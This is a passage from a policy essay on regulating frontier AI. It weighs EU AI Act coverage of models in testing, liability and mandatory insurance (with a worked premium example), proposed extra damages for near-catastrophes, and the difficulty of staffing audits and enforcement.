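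The case may depend on whether the Act covers a model that a company is still testing. Some lawyers say it covers only models already on the market. A Commission official told reporters that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. On that reading, the Commission could punish a company after an escape but would have trouble making it improve an unsafe test beforehand. But the Act also requires developers of the most powerful models to assess risks that arise during development, so courts may have to settle the question.

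### Could liability and insurance do the same job?

Liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes, so legislators don't have to know in advance which precautions work. The company usually knows more about its models than any official does, and liability gives it a reason to use that knowledge. But California's SB 53 lets only the attorney general sue a company for breaking the law's safety rules, so victims still have to rely on ordinary law, such as negligence. Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that the state gave up liability provisions before passing the law.

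Requiring companies to carry insurance can help with the judgment-proof problem, in which a company ignores losses it could never pay. Suppose a start-up worth $2 billion has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a $20 billion accident, and a safeguard costing $30 million a year would halve that chance.

| | Without insurance | With $20 billion of required cover |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost of the risk to the company, no safeguard | 1% × $2 billion = $20 million | Premium of 1% × $20 billion = $200 million |
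| Yearly cost with the safeguard | 0.5% × $2 billion = $10 million | Premium of 0.5% × $20 billion = $100 million |
| What the $30 million safeguard saves the company | $10 million | $100 million |

In this example, the company buys the safeguard only if it is insured, because the safeguard then lowers its premium by $100 million. The premiums leave out the insurer's costs and profit. A start-up that couldn't afford even the lower premium might have to close, as some Texas oil drillers did after the state required insurance.

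The example works only if the insurer can tell whether the safeguard is in place and how much it helps. Fire insurers have records of many thousands of fires, but there has never been a $20 billion AI accident. An insurer that had to guess might charge careful and careless developers the same premium, and then the safeguard would save the company nothing. Insurers would therefore need good audits too.

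Insurance would also cover only a small fraction of the worst losses. The $20 billion in the example is roughly the most that Trout thought commercial insurers could provide for one company. A $10 trillion catastrophe would cost 500 times as much. The American nuclear industry deals with a similar gap by sharing losses. Each site carries about $500 million of private insurance, and if an accident costs more, all the operators contribute, up to a total of about $16 billion. Federal law caps the operators' liability at that total and leaves Congress to decide how to compensate victims for any further losses.

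Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has proposed that courts award extra damages when an AI system causes a small harm that could have been a catastrophe. Companies would then pay for the risk of catastrophe in advance, while they still exist. If an incident did $10 million of damage and had a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming a $10 trillion disaster, the extra damages would be $1 billion.

The 1 in 10,000 probability would be hard to prove. Experts could easily disagree by a factor of 100, which would change the charge from $1 billion to $10 million or $100 billion. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely be more than nine times the actual loss, and this award would be 100 times the loss.

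Liability also deters companies less when harms are hard to trace. A criminal might use three companies' models and a free open one to write a virus, and its victims might never learn that AI was involved. If victims can trace only one harm in ten to the developer responsible, that developer expects to pay ten cents for each dollar of damage. Regulation is better suited to these cases because a regulator can fine a company for skipping a required filter without finding any victims.

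Lawsuits are easier when the victim is a customer. When California sued OpenAI, at least eight other states were already suing the company over harm that ChatGPT allegedly did to its users, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Saved conversations can help connect a user's injury to the product. People harmed through someone else's use of a model usually have no such record.

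### Would enforcement work for something as new as AI?

Auditors and regulators both need experts on frontier models, who are scarce. In late 2025, California's attorney general was still planning to hire an AI expert and some technologists to help enforce the state's new laws, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). The later jobs of people who worked on *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie report on putting SB 53 into practice, show how small the field is. One of the writers has since joined Anthropic, another has joined the California agency that receives incident reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

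A fee on developers could fund salaries for auditors and officials that compete with what the companies pay, as the nuclear industry's institute did for its inspectors. People would still need time to gain experience, so the first audits would have to concentrate on the few most capable models. Europe's code already lets a developer go without outside evaluators if it has looked for qualified ones and can't find any, so a regulator would need to check how hard the developer looked.

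Audits can also become a formality. An auditor may confirm that a company has a safety team and a board committee without finding out whether either has ever stopped anything. Outside certification of the chemical industry's code had no clear effect on pollution or accidents, perhaps for this reason. Gujarat's auditors measured pollution from factories, and AI auditors can also measure results by trying to bypass a model's filters and counting how often they succeed.

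Another objection is that laws can't keep up with AI. Singer and colleagues write that acting too early may lock in rules that don't work, while waiting leaves people exposed. They favour letting companies design their own precautions while the government checks the results. That works only if the government really checks, which California's doesn't yet. Courts are even slower. California sued four months after the Hugging Face attack, and a final judgment could come after OpenAI has replaced every model involved. A judge can order changes before then, but only if the state makes a strong enough case early.

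Companies' worries about trade secrets and theft are a reason to keep some findings from the public, but not from a regulator. In Gujarat, pollution probably fell because the plants expected the regulator to act on accurate reports. The White House Accord has no regulator to act on audit reports. Without one, auditors can put pressure on a company mainly by publishing what they find.
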